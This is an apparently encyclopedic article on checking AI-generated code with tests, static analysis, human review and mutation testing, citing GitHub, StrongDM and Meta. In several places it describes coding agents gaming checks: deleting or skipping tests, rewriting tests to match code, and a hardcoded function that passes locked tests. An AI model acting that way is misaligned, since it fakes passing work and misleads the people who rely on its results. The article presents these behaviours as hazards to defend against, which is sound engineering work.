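# Test-based and tool-assisted review of AI-generated code

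## How code is checked, and what changes when a model writes it

Test-based and tool-assisted review of AI-generated code is the practice of checking programs written by AI models before they go into use, with tests, automatic analysis and human or machine reviewers. Programmers have checked one another's work in these ways for decades. The practice has drawn new attention since large language models, which generate text and code from written requests, began to produce a large share of new software. Much of that code works. Garousi, Aliyeva and Tüzün (2026) reviewed 24 studies in *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* and found that quality varied a good deal between studies, with both improvements and risks. They also repeat a common warning from practitioners that generated code can appear plausible while resting on a wrong assumption. Such an error is a subtle defect if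 the code builds, looks plausible and passes the obvious checks. Careful checking is mostly for finding subtle defects, because cruder errors usually stop the program from running.

### One change, from request to merge

Suppose a programmer wants a function that accepts a string only if it consists of exactly two groups of lowercase letters joined by one underscore, such as "aa_bb". She gives the job to a coding agent, an AI system that edits files, runs commands and tests, and proposes whole changes. A change is a set of proposed edits to a codebase (a team's shared source code) that others examine as a unit.

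*LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) takes an example from a public collection of short Python exercises. The exercise asks for a function that returns true if the input "contains sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore". The wording doesn't specify how many sequences are allowed, but the collection's hidden reference solution allows exactly two. Given this request, text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that newer ones have long surpassed, produced several candidates that looked right and handled the empty string and "aa_bb" correctly. It could also produce code that accepted "aa_bb_cc", which the reference solution rejects. A stronger model may make this mistake less often, but no model can determine from that sentence alone how many sequences the person intended.

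Say the agent writes this:

```python
import re

def is_joined_pair(s: str) -> bool:
    return re.search(r'^[a-z]+(_[a-z]+)+$', s) is not None
```

The part in quotation marks is a regular expression, a pattern that describes a set of strings. The caret marks the start of the string, the dollar sign marks its end, and `[a-z]+` stands for one or more lowercase letters. The fault lies in the plus sign after the closing parenthesis, which lets the underscore and the letters behind it repeat, so that the function accepts "aa_bb_cc". A more plausible version leaves the repetition out:

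```python
    return re.search(r'^[a-z]+_[a-z]+$', s) is not None
```

The two differ by three characters. Even the better one has a flaw. In Python, the dollar sign also matches just before a line break at the end of a string, so the function accepts "aa_bb" followed by a line break. Whether that matters depends on where the strings come from.

The agent's first version has to get through the build, the step that turns source code into a program that can run. In Python, this amounts to little more than loading the file and the libraries it needs, and the faulty function loads without an error.

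Next come the tests. A test runs code on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. Whatever decides whether the result is right is the oracle: an expected value, a rule, a reference program or a person. The agent supplies two tests of its own:

```python
assert is_joined_pair("aa_bb")
assert not is_joined_pair("")
```

Both versions of the function pass. A third line, `assert not is_joined_pair("aa_bb_cc")`, would distinguish them, but only if whoever writes it takes the expected answer from what the programmer wanted. A test is independent if its expected result does not come from the code under test. An agent could instead run its own function on "aa_bb_cc", see that it returns true, and write "true" into the test as the expected answer. That test would pass, and it would fail if someone later corrected the function. Tests made this way can serve as regression tests,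 which check that existing behaviour has not changed, but they cannot show that the behaviour was right.

Static analysis, the automatic inspection of code without running it, finds other kinds of errors. Type checking, one form of it, verifies that each piece of code receives and returns the kind of value its author declared. If the agent had returned the result of `re.search` directly, a type checker would have reported an error, because `re.search` returns a match object or nothing, and the function is declared to return true or false. The type checker would not catch the wrong answer for "aa_bb_cc", because a wrong "true" is still a value of the right type.

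Many teams turn such checks into gates, automatic checks that a change must pass before anyone can merge it into the shared codebase. On the code-hosting service GitHub, a proposed change is called a pull request; Google calls it a changelist. GitHub's *Pull requests* describes a separate tab that shows the results of automated tests and builds. GitHub's guide to reviewing AI-generated code recommends running the build, the tests and static analysis first, then asking whether the code solves the right problem, whether it is readable, and whether the outside packages it relies on exist and are trustworthy. The guide also tells reviewers to watch for tests that an AI tool has deleted or skipped instead of fixing, which lets a change pass the gate without any improvement in the code.

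The remaining check is code review, the examination of a change by someone or something other than its author before the merge. At Google, essentially every change goes through it. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual process. The author opens a pull request, and the author or a tool picks one or more reviewers. They read the edits and attach comments to particular lines, the author revises, and the reviewers accept the change, reject it or wait for another round. This process is a lighter form of the older code inspection, which used structured meetings with assigned roles. The purposes of review include finding defects and spreading knowledge of the codebase through a team.

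If the reviewer of `is_joined_pair` sees passing tests and a tidy pattern and approves the code, the fault becomes an escaped defect, one that passes every check and reaches the merged code. The reviewer's mistake is called overreliance, which means accepting a model's output when it is wrong.

When an agent writes code, it is also less clear who counts as the author. The programmer who requested the code may be the only person who reads it, and that reading can be counted either as a review or as an author checking her own work. Any figure for how much AI-written code is reviewed depends on that choice. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) analysed pull requests on public GitHub projects and found that agents' changes received independent review more often than human changes if the requester's reading counted as review, and less often if it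 didn't.

### What strains the checks

Agarwal and colleagues studied what practitioners write about reviewing AI-generated code. They used language models to label passages in a sample of 3,100 blog articles and Reddit threads, then built a causal theory from the labels by hand. They attribute much of the strain on review to the code's opacity, surface plausibility and volume.

Opacity means that nobody may have formed the intent behind the code. A reviewer who wonders whether `is_joined_pair` should allow three groups would normally ask the author. If the author only forwarded what an agent produced, the reviewer has to spend time reconstructing the intent and may end up with no standard to judge the code against. Newman and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at one large software company in July and August 2026. Among those who had worked before AI tools wrote code, 49% said that authors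 now fail to explain a change more often, and 26% said less often. Written descriptions seem to have improved, although they evidently do not replace an author who can answer a question. 47% said that descriptions now lack the context they need less often, and 20% said more often.

Surface plausibility means that generated code reads as clean and idiomatic whether it is right or wrong. Agarwal and colleagues propose that reviewers take this clean style as a sign of safety, look less closely and approve faster. They also propose that reviewers who distrust AI code on principle read it more closely and more slowly, which would partly counter the problem. In the survey, 40% of developers reported meeting subtly incorrect code more often than before, and 26% less often. One developer told Newman and colleagues that the team had merged a change that fixed the problem at hand before noticing that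 it would have broken the way nearly everyone views mail.

Volume makes both problems worse. Sixty percent of the developers said they receive overly large changes more often, against 13% who said less often, and 56% found it harder to keep up with reviews, against 22% who found it easier. In the records of one firm that set out to double its output, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found that pull requests grew 3.1 times while the pool of reviewers grew 1.5 times.

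The survey and the theory are both weaker evidence than a count of defects would be. The survey records impressions at a single company, from about 9% of the people invited. "More often" may only mean that there is more code, with the same share of it wrong. Agarwal and colleagues describe their theory as proposed, and their sources include vendors' advocacy and possibly model-written text. Still, the developers' reports and the practitioners' arguments support the same conclusion.

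### How people check in practice

Professional teams have gates and assigned reviewers, but many other people who write programs have neither. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) gives a good view of their habits. In July and August 2025, the study asked researchers who program, nearly all in the United States and most at universities, to recall one specific task for which they had used an AI tool and describe how they decided the output was acceptable. The team could classify 506 of the accounts. Many respondents named more than one check, so the shares below overlap.

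| How the respondent checked the code | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Ran it | 52.8% |
| Inspected its output, other than plots | 22.5% |
| Read it | 19.4% |
| Looked at a plot it produced | 16.2% |
| Compared the result with a known one | 7.5% |
| Used a test suite | 2.8% |
| Asked the AI tool to explain it | 2.8% |
| Asked a colleague or supervisor | 2.0% |
| Compared with a different AI tool | 0.4% |

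O'Brien and colleagues counted a phrase like "I tested the suggestion" as running the code, and counted an answer as using a test suite only if it clearly meant a set of automated tests. That rule and the brevity of people's answers both lower the test figure. Nearly 29% of the same respondents said elsewhere in the survey that they regularly use unit tests, which check small pieces of a program one at a time. The shares are therefore lower bounds on what people did. They also come from a time when most respondents typed questions to ChatGPT, and few used agents that can run code and write tests unprompted.

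A quick look is enough to check some results. A researcher who asks for thicker lines on a graph can see whether the lines are thicker. When the task is to clean or merge data, a run without errors shows very little about whether the code is correct. Scientists also often write code because they do not yet know the answer, so they have no oracle, meaning no known correct result to compare the output with. Someone who runs the faulty `is_joined_pair` on "aa_bb" sees "true", as expected, and may well stop testing.

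More troublingly, respondents' confidence that they had judged the output correctly correlated with their confidence in the AI tool (0.33) and in doing the task alone (0.30), where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. O'Brien and colleagues found no reliable relation between that confidence and which checks people reported, or how many. Brief written accounts are a coarse measure of checking and could hide a real link. On this evidence, though, a programmer's feeling of having checked carefully is a poor guide to how much checking took place.

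O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it matters whether a check brings in something from outside the exchange between the person and the tool, such as a hand calculation, an older program or another person. Running the code, looking over the result and asking the same model to explain itself all stay inside that exchange.

### Why overlap between checks matters

In a hypothetical example, 30 of 1,000 changes contain a subtle defect. A reviewer who reads every change catches 40% of the defects, or 12, and misses 18. Tests then catch 60% of those 18, so 7.2 defects escape on average.

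That calculation assumes that the tests catch the same share of the defects the reader missed as of those the reader caught, which may not be true. Suppose the tests catch 18 of the 30 defects (60%), including all 12 that the reader found. The tests then catch only 6 of the 18 defects the reader missed, and 12 escape. If the tests and the reader instead have no catches in common, together they catch all 30 and none escape. The same two catch rates can therefore let through anywhere from 0 to 12 defects.

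If reading catches a share *r* of the defects and tests catch a share *t*, the share that escapes is (1 − *r*)(1 − *t*) when their misses are independent, and 1 minus the larger of *r* and *t* when one check catches everything the other does. In the second case, a team could train its reviewers to catch 60% of the defects instead of 40%, and the same 12 would still escape if the tests already found all the extra ones. So whether two checks miss the same defects matters as much as how good each check is.

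Reading and testing can both miss a fault because of a single misunderstanding, rather than by chance. A programmer who takes the request to mean "two or more groups" will approve the faulty pattern when she reads it, and will then write a test that expects "aa_bb_cc" to pass. Her test is independent in the sense defined above, since she took the answer from her own understanding and not from the code, but it misses the same fault that she missed when reading. The same problem could arise when one model writes both the code and its tests.

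People disagree about which check deserves the most effort. Some hold that a person should read every change, because somebody has to understand the code and take responsibility for it. Others would put the effort into independent tests, including tools that generate thousands of inputs nobody would think to try. Advocates of type checks, static analysis and proofs want guarantees that do not depend on which examples someone chose to test. A growing number would have a second model review the code, because they believe people cannot keep up with the volume.

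## The case for a person reading every change

Matteo Collina chairs the technical steering committee of Node.js, software that runs JavaScript outside the browser. He now gives most incoming bugs to an AI model first, but he still reads every line before it ships. *The Human in the Loop* (2026), an issue of his newsletter Adventures in Nodeland, explains why passing tests are not enough for him. When a model fixes a security hole, he checks whether the fix prevents the attack and whether it is the right fix. For a new feature, he asks whether it suits the architecture and whether older code that depends on the project will still work.

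Tests can't catch a violation of a requirement nobody wrote down, or show whether the work was worth doing. Danjou (2026), in *The Code Review Bottleneck Is You*, gives the example of a correct restructuring of a feature that the company will drop next quarter. Osmani (2026), in *Human judgment doesn't leave the software factory. It relocates*, imagines asking an agent to add GitHub as a login option. The page has room for only three options, so the agent removes one that customers wanted. If it also edits the tests to match the new list, every check passes. A reviewer who knows the customers would have a fair chance of noticing the mistake.

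### Who answers for the code

The second argument is about responsibility. In *Your job is to deliver code you have proven to work*, Willison (2025) argues that a computer can never be accountable, so the person who submits the code must be. This has practical consequences when code breaks. In *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works* (2026), Osmani, a software engineer and author, asks how the engineer on call can debug a failure at two in the morning if the original author can't explain why the code worked. Collina admits he has shipped contributions he did not fully understand, and says the bugs in them were harder to fix.

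But people often answer for work they haven't read. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like* (2026), Willison admits that he no longer reviews every line his agents write, even for production software. If another team gave him a service for resizing images, he would read its documentation, try it on some images and open the code only if something went wrong. He has started to treat agents the same way, which makes him uneasy because an agent, unlike a team, has no reputation to lose. He also worries that each piece of unread code that turns out fine makes him more likely to trust the next one when he shouldn't.

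So the argument from responsibility also needs the premise that the responsible person finds out what she is answering for by reading the change. Spinellis, a software engineering researcher, comes close to stating this premise in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*. A programmer who changes unfamiliar code by hand has to understand it first. When an agent makes the change and the automatic checks pass, she can approve the code in the mistaken belief that she understands it. Spinellis cites psychological research in which students overestimated how well they could explain devices such as sewing machines and can openers. He concludes that working with AI requires a better understanding of the system than working without it, and he asks reviewers to be more vigilant.

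His argument also counts against relying on reviewers. If reviewers can't tell whether they understand a change, their approval is weak evidence that they do. Explaining the change to a colleague is a harder test of their understanding than their own feeling that they understand it.

### What a team learns from review

ezyang (2025), in *Code review as human alignment, in the era of LLMs*, describes a common fault in generated code. Models add needless safety checks, for instance testing whether a value is a number in a place where the rest of the system guarantees that it is. ezyang, who works on the machine-learning library PyTorch, could paste his objections straight into a coding agent and have the checks removed. He comments to the author instead, because the author either did not read the code or did not know about the guarantee. Mechanical faults, in his view, should be gone before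 a colleague sees the change. The review is for agreeing on how the system is meant to work.

Ronacher (2026), in *The Tower Keeps Rising*, explains what happens to a team that stops reading every change. Before agents, writes Ronacher, who created the popular Python web tool Flask, anyone who wanted to alter a colleague's storage code usually had to read it and ask questions, and both of them found out whether they still agreed about how it worked. Now one developer can have an agent add a login system while a second adds caching and a third rebuilds the database. Each change may be reasonable alone, and none of the three has to talk to the others. The software keeps running, so nobody is warned that the team no longer shares an understanding of it. Something similar happened to Osmani on a smaller scale. He merged an agent's feature for marking favourites after the tests passed and a quick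 look in the browser. When he came back a few days later to adjust it, he could not explain how it worked.

Glyph values review for these reasons but doesn't think it suits generated code. In *What Is Code Review For?*, Glyph argues that review exists to pass a team's habits to new members and to bring in fresh ideas from them, and that tools should catch bugs because people tire too quickly to do it well. A model does not learn from a reviewer's comments as a colleague would, and Glyph concludes that teams cannot rely on review to inspect its output. ezyang would answer that the comments are meant for the person running the model. But nobody learns from them if there is no such person, or if that person forwards them to an agent without reading them.

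### Making changes small enough to read

None of this is possible when a change is too big for a person to understand. Osmani reports that the maintainers of the programming language OCaml turned down a 13,000-line AI-generated change because nobody had the time to review it, though the code was not necessarily bad.

Google's *Small CLs* recommends the usual remedy, which is to limit each change to one self-contained thing. About 100 lines is usually reasonable and 1,000 usually too many, though Google leaves the decision to the reviewer. A 200-line change may be fine in one file but would usually be too large if spread across 50. Reviewers may reject a change for its size alone. Chromium, the open-source project behind the Chrome browser, offers different working advice, suggesting that changes stay under 500 lines including tests.

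Google also asks authors to put refactoring, which reorganises code without altering what it does, in a separate change from new features and bug fixes. A reviewer needs to check that a refactoring leaves behaviour unchanged and that a bug fix changes it correctly, so mixing the two forces her to work out which check applies to each line. Small cleanups, such as giving a local variable a better name, can be included in a feature or bug-fix change. Tests for new behaviour belong in the same change as the behaviour.

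Authors who split their work this way can stack changes, building the second on top of the first while the first is still in review. Every change in the stack must leave the whole system working once it is merged, because other people are using the code in the meantime. Google advises writing small changes from the start, since splitting a finished one can be a lot of work. But Willison, in *Anti-patterns*, says that a coding agent can easily handle the mechanics of splitting, although someone still has to check that the pieces make sense.

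The author should also give the reviewer evidence that the change works. Willison asks for a manual test, ideally shown as a list of commands with their output, or a screen recording if the change is visual. He also asks for an automated test that fails if the change is reverted, because a test that passes either way doesn't show that the change works. Osmani would add a sentence or two on the change's purpose, a risk level, a note of which parts a model wrote, and one or two places where the author most wants a human opinion. Agents also write convincing descriptions, so Willison wants authors to check those before asking anyone else to read them. ezyang goes further with his own changes. If he finds an agent's solution hard to follow, he tells the agent to try another way until the result is obviously correct.

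### Splitting a 900-line change

Suppose a shop adds a $3 handling fee to small orders and waives it from $100. The owner asks an agent to waive the fee on orders of $50 or more, counted before discounts. The agent returns a change of 900 lines. About 560 of them, in 45 files, rename a field in the order record from `total` to `subtotal`. Another 300 move the module that prints receipts into a different folder. The last 40 alter the fee rule and its tests. Somewhere in the middle, the reviewer comes to this, where a minus sign marks a removed line and a plus sign an added one:

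```diff
-    if order.total >= 100:
+    if order.subtotal > 50:
         return 0
```

Suppose a reviewer has scrolled past hundreds of lines in which `total` becomes `subtotal` when she reaches the line that waives a fee for orders of at least $50. She expects to see the 50, and can easily miss that `>=` (at least) has become `>` (more than), so a customer whose order is exactly $50 still pays the fee.

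Now the author splits the work into a stack of three changes, starting with the rename. Its reviewer checks that only the name has changed and that nothing still uses the old one. Editors and type checkers find most uses in the code, but the name may also occur in a database query or in data that another program reads. The rename is still a large change, at 560 lines. Google accepts, in a one-page sheet from its testing blog, that some refactorings have to touch dozens of files at once, and says such a change can still be focused.

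The move comes second. The reviewer confirms that the file's contents are unchanged and that everything that loads the module now points to the new folder, including any settings file that gives the module's location as text. If the module finds its receipt templates through a path relative to its own folder, the move may break it.

That leaves 40 lines for the third change, and the reviewer can hold them against the owner's request. What happens at $49.99, and at exactly $50? Did the expected results in the tests come from the request or from the code? Does a customer who returns the goods get the fee back? The missing equals sign is much easier to see here. The author restores it, and the line becomes:

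```diff
-    if order.subtotal >= 100:
+    if order.subtotal >= 50:
         return 0
```

It looks right but is wrong, because the field has always held the amount *after* discounts. For $60 of goods with a $15 coupon, it holds 45, so the customer pays a fee that the owner wanted to waive. The rename didn't change any behaviour, so its reviewer had no reason to object on those grounds. The reviewer of the third change saw a field called `subtotal` and took it for the sum before discounts, as most people would. She might have questioned this in the original 900-line version, where the old name `total` was directly above the new one, but the split removed that clue.

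To catch an interaction like this, the first reviewer has to check that the new name is accurate as well as consistent. It would also help if one person read the whole stack, or if the author ran a discounted order through the finished checkout.

### Sorting changes by risk

Few teams can give every change this much attention, and most advocates would vary how closely they read. Volkov (2026), in *The Z/L Continuum*, lists the work that a person needs to review line by line: logins, money transfers, permissions, and irreversible changes to data. Danjou, whose company sells tools for merging code, would automatically merge routine dependency updates that pass their checks, skim refactorings whose tests pass, and save close reading for changes that alter behaviour or are hard to reverse.

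Ronacher and Poncela Cubeiro (2026), in *The Friction Is Your Judgment*, describe a review tool that separates faults an agent can fix from decisions a person should make. Changing the structure of a live database is one of those decisions, because the risk depends partly on how much data the database holds, which the edited lines do not show.

Under these rules, a reviewer in the shop example would read the fee change carefully and the rename only briefly, although the trouble started with the rename. Ronacher and Poncela Cubeiro describe a similar case, in which a program can't read its settings file and carries on with default values. The added lines look like ordinary tidying, and someone discovers the mistake two hours later, after the program has written incorrect records to the database. Sorting by risk saves attention, but somebody has to understand a change fairly well to know it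 is safe to skim.

### The charge that review is a formality

Bristowe, in *Code review is theater now*, says that the careful reader in these accounts hardly exists, and that reviewers open a change, type "LGTM" (looks good to me) and approve it. He doubts that smaller changes would help. If a 40,000-line change were split into 4,000 changes of ten lines, he argues, a person could read each one and still not know whether the whole is right, because she took no part in the reasoning behind it. He grants that review spreads knowledge and catches design faults. For everything else he wants automatic checks on the way to release, which is his employer Octopus Deploy's line of business. Some researchers would go further and drop the human reader altogether.

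Advocates of reading every change mostly accept the description. Ronacher and Poncela Cubeiro say that reviewers skip or rubber-stamp changes when more people produce code than can take responsibility for it, and that a 5,000-line change makes this more likely just when careful review matters most. They propose keeping some of the friction. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Quality*, lists three options for a team whose checks can't keep up: expand the checks, slow the agents down, or accept lower quality. Those who want a person to read everything have to seriously consider slowing the agents down. Smaller changes are easier to follow, but three changes of 300 lines contain as much to read as one of 900, so reviewers have less to read only if agents produce less. That means giving up some of the speed for which teams adopted agents. Poncela Cubeiro recalls that the time these tools first saved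 her soon turned into an expectation that everyone would ship more.

Several advocates have already softened their position, which leaves Collina's rule at the strict end of the range of opinion. By June 2026, in *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani considered the idea that a human reads every line to be finished, though he still wanted a person to own each merge and to read the parts where a mistake would do serious harm. In August, Willison wrote that looking over every line had never been the most effective way to validate a change.

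Even the milder versions depend on a claim that evidence could refute. If reading is worth the effort, reviewers given small changes and enough time will find defects that tests and static analysis miss, and more of them than reviewers given the same code in one large change. Many of these defects should be subtle, like the one in the handling fee.

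## The case for independent tests

A single test would have exposed the handling-fee fault, even if nobody had noticed the misleading field name. A customer who buys $60 of goods with a $15 coupon should pay $45, but the faulty code charges $48. The person writing this test needs to know the shop's rule but doesn't need to read the code. The shop can then rerun the test after every later change with almost no extra work, whereas a reviewer has to read each change.

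People who would put most of a team's effort into tests argue that users experience a program's behavior, not its source code. Agents also write code faster than people can read it, but computers can run tests about as fast as agents produce changes. They conclude that people should focus on deciding what the code must do. *SDAD* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) proposes a workflow based on this idea, in which people write a precise specification, agents build from it, separate agents verify the result, and a person signs it off.

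### Software that nobody reads

In July 2025, StrongDM, a company that sells software for controlling access to other computer systems, set up a three-person team to build software without writing any code by hand. McCarthy (2026), then the company's chief technology officer and a member of the team, describes the results in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*. He gives two rules for such a "software factory": people must not write the code, and they must not review it.

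The experiment made little progress until the team added tests, and then the agent took shortcuts. A function that only returns "true" will pass a narrowly written test, and an agent can rewrite a test stored in the codebase to match the code. So the team switched to what it calls scenarios, which describe something a user does from start to finish, and often stored them outside the codebase. A model judges the outcome of each run. The team measures success by "satisfaction", the share of all runs through all scenarios that would probably satisfy the user. This measure can obscure a rare but serious failure, because a run that gives a stranger access to payroll counts the same as one that ends in a clumsy message.

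The team had agents build working imitations of Slack, Google Drive and other services its software connects to. It could then run thousands of scenarios an hour and test failures that would be dangerous to try on the real services. In *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software*, Willison (2026), who visited the team in October 2025, compares the hidden scenarios to an outside testing department, which is expensive but very effective.

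A commenter in the Hacker News discussion *Software factories and the agentic moment* argued that if a clone is wrong, the results of testing against it will be wrong too. Willison reports that Jay Taylor, who built the clones, addressed this by aiming for full compatibility with the most popular public client libraries, the ready-made code that other programs use to communicate with each service. StrongDM's agents did not write that standard, but it is incomplete because a clone can return a well-formed reply to "remove this user" while leaving the user's access in place.

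The same commenter doubted that outside testing would find security holes. Testers seldom try SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into an ordinary form, unless someone who understands the code guides them. A reader on Hacker News spent a few minutes with the team's released code and found several likely bugs, including places where the program ignores an error and continues with a default value. The reader was not certain that any of them were real. The team promised to have agents work on them, and conceded that human experts can still beat the models in general. If so, a team that bans human review loses something useful.

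In the same discussion, one commenter wrote that an agent had deleted a single entry from a large table by going through the whole table, although the table allowed direct deletion. Someone replied that the programmer should state how fast the operation must be and test for that, without looking at the code. A third person objected that two operations can each meet their time limit when run separately but miss it when one runs straight after the other, and that nobody can specify every such combination in advance.

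McCarthy's account gives no defect counts, so it can't show whether scenarios work as well as human review. In frontpage's copy of another Hacker News discussion, Willison points out that only StrongDM's AI lab worked this way, and that the company did not yet build its core product like this. Cost is another obstacle. McCarthy says a team spending less than $1,000 a day per engineer on AI models has room for improvement. Willison calculates that this comes to $20,000 a month per engineer and finds the method far less interesting at that price.

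Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects that the approach inverts how society assigns responsibility for software, and that regulation is not ready for it. StrongDM says people remain in charge of the intent, the scenarios and the constraints. A Hacker News commenter replied that the scenarios are then the real code, which people curate as they always have. That seems right, and it means somebody has to review the scenarios as carefully as code.

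### Four kinds of independence

StrongDM moved its scenarios so that agents could not tamper with them, which is one form of independence. A test can also be independent in who writes it, when it is written and where its expected result comes from, and a team can secure any one of these four forms without the others. For example, a test of whether `is_joined_pair` accepts "aa_bb_cc" should expect a rejection, because the programmer wants exactly two groups.

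Someone other than the coding agent can write the test. A colleague may well read the request differently and notice that three groups should fail. But having him write the test doesn't help if he copies the expected answer from the function's output.

Writing the test before the code prevents the agent from copying the code's output into the test, since there is no output yet. It doesn't help if the agent has already misread the request as "two or more groups", because the test will repeat the mistake and the code will pass.

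Hiding a test from the coding agent prevents two ways of passing it without fixing the code. If the agent can edit `assert not is_joined_pair("aa_bb_cc")`, it can delete `not`. If it can only read the line, it can still add a special case to the function that rejects "aa_bb_cc" but wrongly accepts "aa_bb_cc_dd".

The expected answer, "false", can come from the programmer, a written rule, an older program that handled the same strings, or the code under test. An answer copied from the code under test can't show that the code is right, no matter who wrote the test or where the team keeps it. The other precautions help protect the source of the answer. Even a test that the agent wrote after the code, in a file it can edit, would catch the fault if the agent took "false" from a clear specification.

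### Writing the tests first

Test-first work with an agent combines these precautions. The programmer begins with examples of what she wants:

```python
def test_pair():
    assert is_joined_pair("aa_bb")

def test_empty():
    assert not is_joined_pair("")

def test_three_groups():
    assert not is_joined_pair("aa_bb_cc")
```

The third example makes her settle a question that her request in English left open.

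Next she confirms that the tests fail. All three fail before the function is written, but this proves little because any test of a missing function would. She learns more by running them on two dummy functions. One that always returns "true" fails the second and third tests, and one that always returns "false" fails the first. Each test therefore rejects at least one wrong program, whereas a test that both dummies passed would be useless.

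Then she locks the tests. Telling the agent not to change them is weak protection, since it may not follow the instruction. It is safer to deny the agent permission to edit the test files and have the gate run a protected copy. The gate should also confirm that all three tests ran, in case the agent has changed a setting so that some are skipped.

Now the agent writes code, runs the tests and revises until they pass. It might produce a sensible pattern, or it might produce this:

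```python
def is_joined_pair(s: str) -> bool:
    return s == "aa_bb"
```

The cheating version passes all three locked tests, so the last step uses a held-out set of examples that the agent has never seen. The programmer might include "x_yz", which the function should accept, and two strings it should reject, "Aa_bb" and "aa_bb\n", which ends in a line break. The cheating version fails on "x_yz". The more plausible version from the start, `^[a-z]+_[a-z]+$`, also passes the locked tests but fails on "aa_bb\n".

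A held-out set becomes less useful as the agent learns what is in it. If the programmer tells the agent which string failed, the agent can write a special case for it, and after enough rounds it will have seen the hidden examples. To limit this, she can report the broken rule instead of the string, replace each example she reveals, and keep a few for a final check. StrongDM's agents keep revising until the scenarios come out well, but McCarthy doesn't say how much of a failed scenario they see.

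### Testing the tests

All this effort is wasted if the tests are too weak to notice a fault. Coverage, the usual measure, is the share of a program's lines that run during the tests. Suppose the agent has arrived at a correct function, whose body is a single line:

```python
    return re.fullmatch(r'[a-z]+_[a-z]+', s) is not None
```

`fullmatch` accepts a string only if the pattern fits all of it, including any line break at the end. Any test that calls the function runs this line, so the agent's two original tests, for "aa_bb" and the empty string, reach 100% coverage.

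Mutation testing checks whether tests can detect faults. A tool makes a copy of the program with a small fault in it, called a mutant, and runs the tests on it. If a test fails, it has "killed" the mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests kill.

| Planted fault | Input that reveals it | Do the two tests catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| `is None` in place of `is not None` | "aa_bb" | Yes |
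| `[a-z]+(_[a-z]+)+`, which allows extra groups | "aa_bb_cc" | No |
| `[a-z]*_[a-z]+`, which allows an empty first group | "_bb" | No |
| `[A-Za-z]+_[a-z]+`, which allows capitals in the first group | "Aa_bb" | No |

With full coverage, the two tests score 25%. Adding the test for "aa_bb_cc" raises the score to 50% without changing the coverage at all.

Some mutants can't be killed. Replacing `[a-z]+` with `[a-z][a-z]*` changes the pattern's text but not its meaning, so no test can tell the two apart, and no tool can recognise every such case. Meta's *LLMs Are the Key to Mutation Testing and Better Compliance* (2025) lists other reasons companies have rarely used mutation testing despite more than fifty years of research. Conventional tools produce a huge number of mutants, many of which look nothing like a mistake a programmer would make.

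A high mutation score also doesn't mean the code is correct. Suppose a tool starts from the agent's faulty function, which accepts "aa_bb_cc", and plants a "fault" that happens to remove the repetition, making the mutant correct. To kill this mutant with a test that passes on the existing code, the tool has to assert that "aa_bb_cc" should be accepted, which makes the bug a requirement.

### Planting faults at Meta

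*Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper et al., 2025) describes ACH, a system that uses a language model both to plant faults in code and to write tests for them. ACH starts from a written description of a concern, in this case privacy faults that Meta had found in the past. The model plants a similar fault in a piece of code, judges whether the fault changes the code's behaviour, and writes a test that should pass on the original and fail on the faulty version. ACH keeps the test only if it passes reliably on the original and catches a fault that no existing test catches.

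Late in 2024, Meta ran ACH on 10,795 classes, or units of code, from WhatsApp, Instagram and other products. ACH used Llama 3.1, which newer models have since surpassed. It produced 9,095 mutants, or versions of the code with planted faults, that built and passed the existing tests. It judged that 4,660 of them behaved differently from the original code, and wrote 571 tests. In 93 of 381 mutants that people checked by hand, the model had planted no fault and had only added a comment marking a bug.

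Of the 571 tests, 277 added no line coverage, but each of these caught a planted fault that every earlier test had missed. A tool that kept only tests with new coverage would have discarded them. ACH's tests killed 15% of the mutants, against 2.4% for tests from an older Meta tool that targets uncovered lines. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (2025) reports scores of about 89% for a similar method, but on two collections of short Java exercises. Meta's mutants were harder to kill, since they came from large products and had already survived the existing tests.

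Engineers reviewed 191 of ACH's tests in two organised sessions and accepted 140, or 73%. The Messenger team accepted 90 of 100 and the WhatsApp team 50 of 91. Foster and colleagues think the gap may reflect the two teams' habits, in which case acceptance is a rough guide to a test's worth. Reviewers judged only 36% of the tests relevant to privacy, but often accepted others for covering an awkward special case. None of these figures is a count of real bugs. ACH's tests must pass on the current code, so they can catch later mistakes but not existing ones.

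### Tests made for a single change

Meta's next system looks for bugs in the change under review. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that pass on the old version of the code and fail on the new one. For example, if an agent rewrote a correct `is_joined_pair` so that it accepted a third group, a test that checks that "aa_bb_cc" is rejected would pass before the rewrite and fail after it. Meta (2026) argues that such tests suit the pace of coding agents because nobody has to maintain them.

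A failure on the new version is only a candidate, since the author may have meant to change the behaviour. One of Meta's methods simply treats the change as if it were a planted fault and looks for a test that tells old from new. The other has a model infer the purpose of the change from its code, title and summary, and list what could go wrong in carrying it out. The system plants those mistakes in the old code, generates tests that catch them, and runs the tests on the actual change. Becker and colleagues compared both with tests written in ignorance of the change:

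| How Meta generated the tests | Tests | Candidates | Changes with a candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the old code, with no further goal | 4,499 | 89 (2.0%) | 3.6% |
| From the old code, guided by mutants (ACH) | 754 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| Treating the change as a fault | 1,621 | 41 (2.5%) | 4.0% |
| From the change's purpose and risks | 811 | 52 (6.4%) | 7.9% |

A headline at the technology news site InfoQ, *Meta Reports 4x Higher Bug Detection with Just-in-Time Testing* (2026), overstates this result. The fourfold gain is in candidates, before anyone had checked whether they were bugs. The best method in the table found candidates in about twice as many changes as the simplest one.

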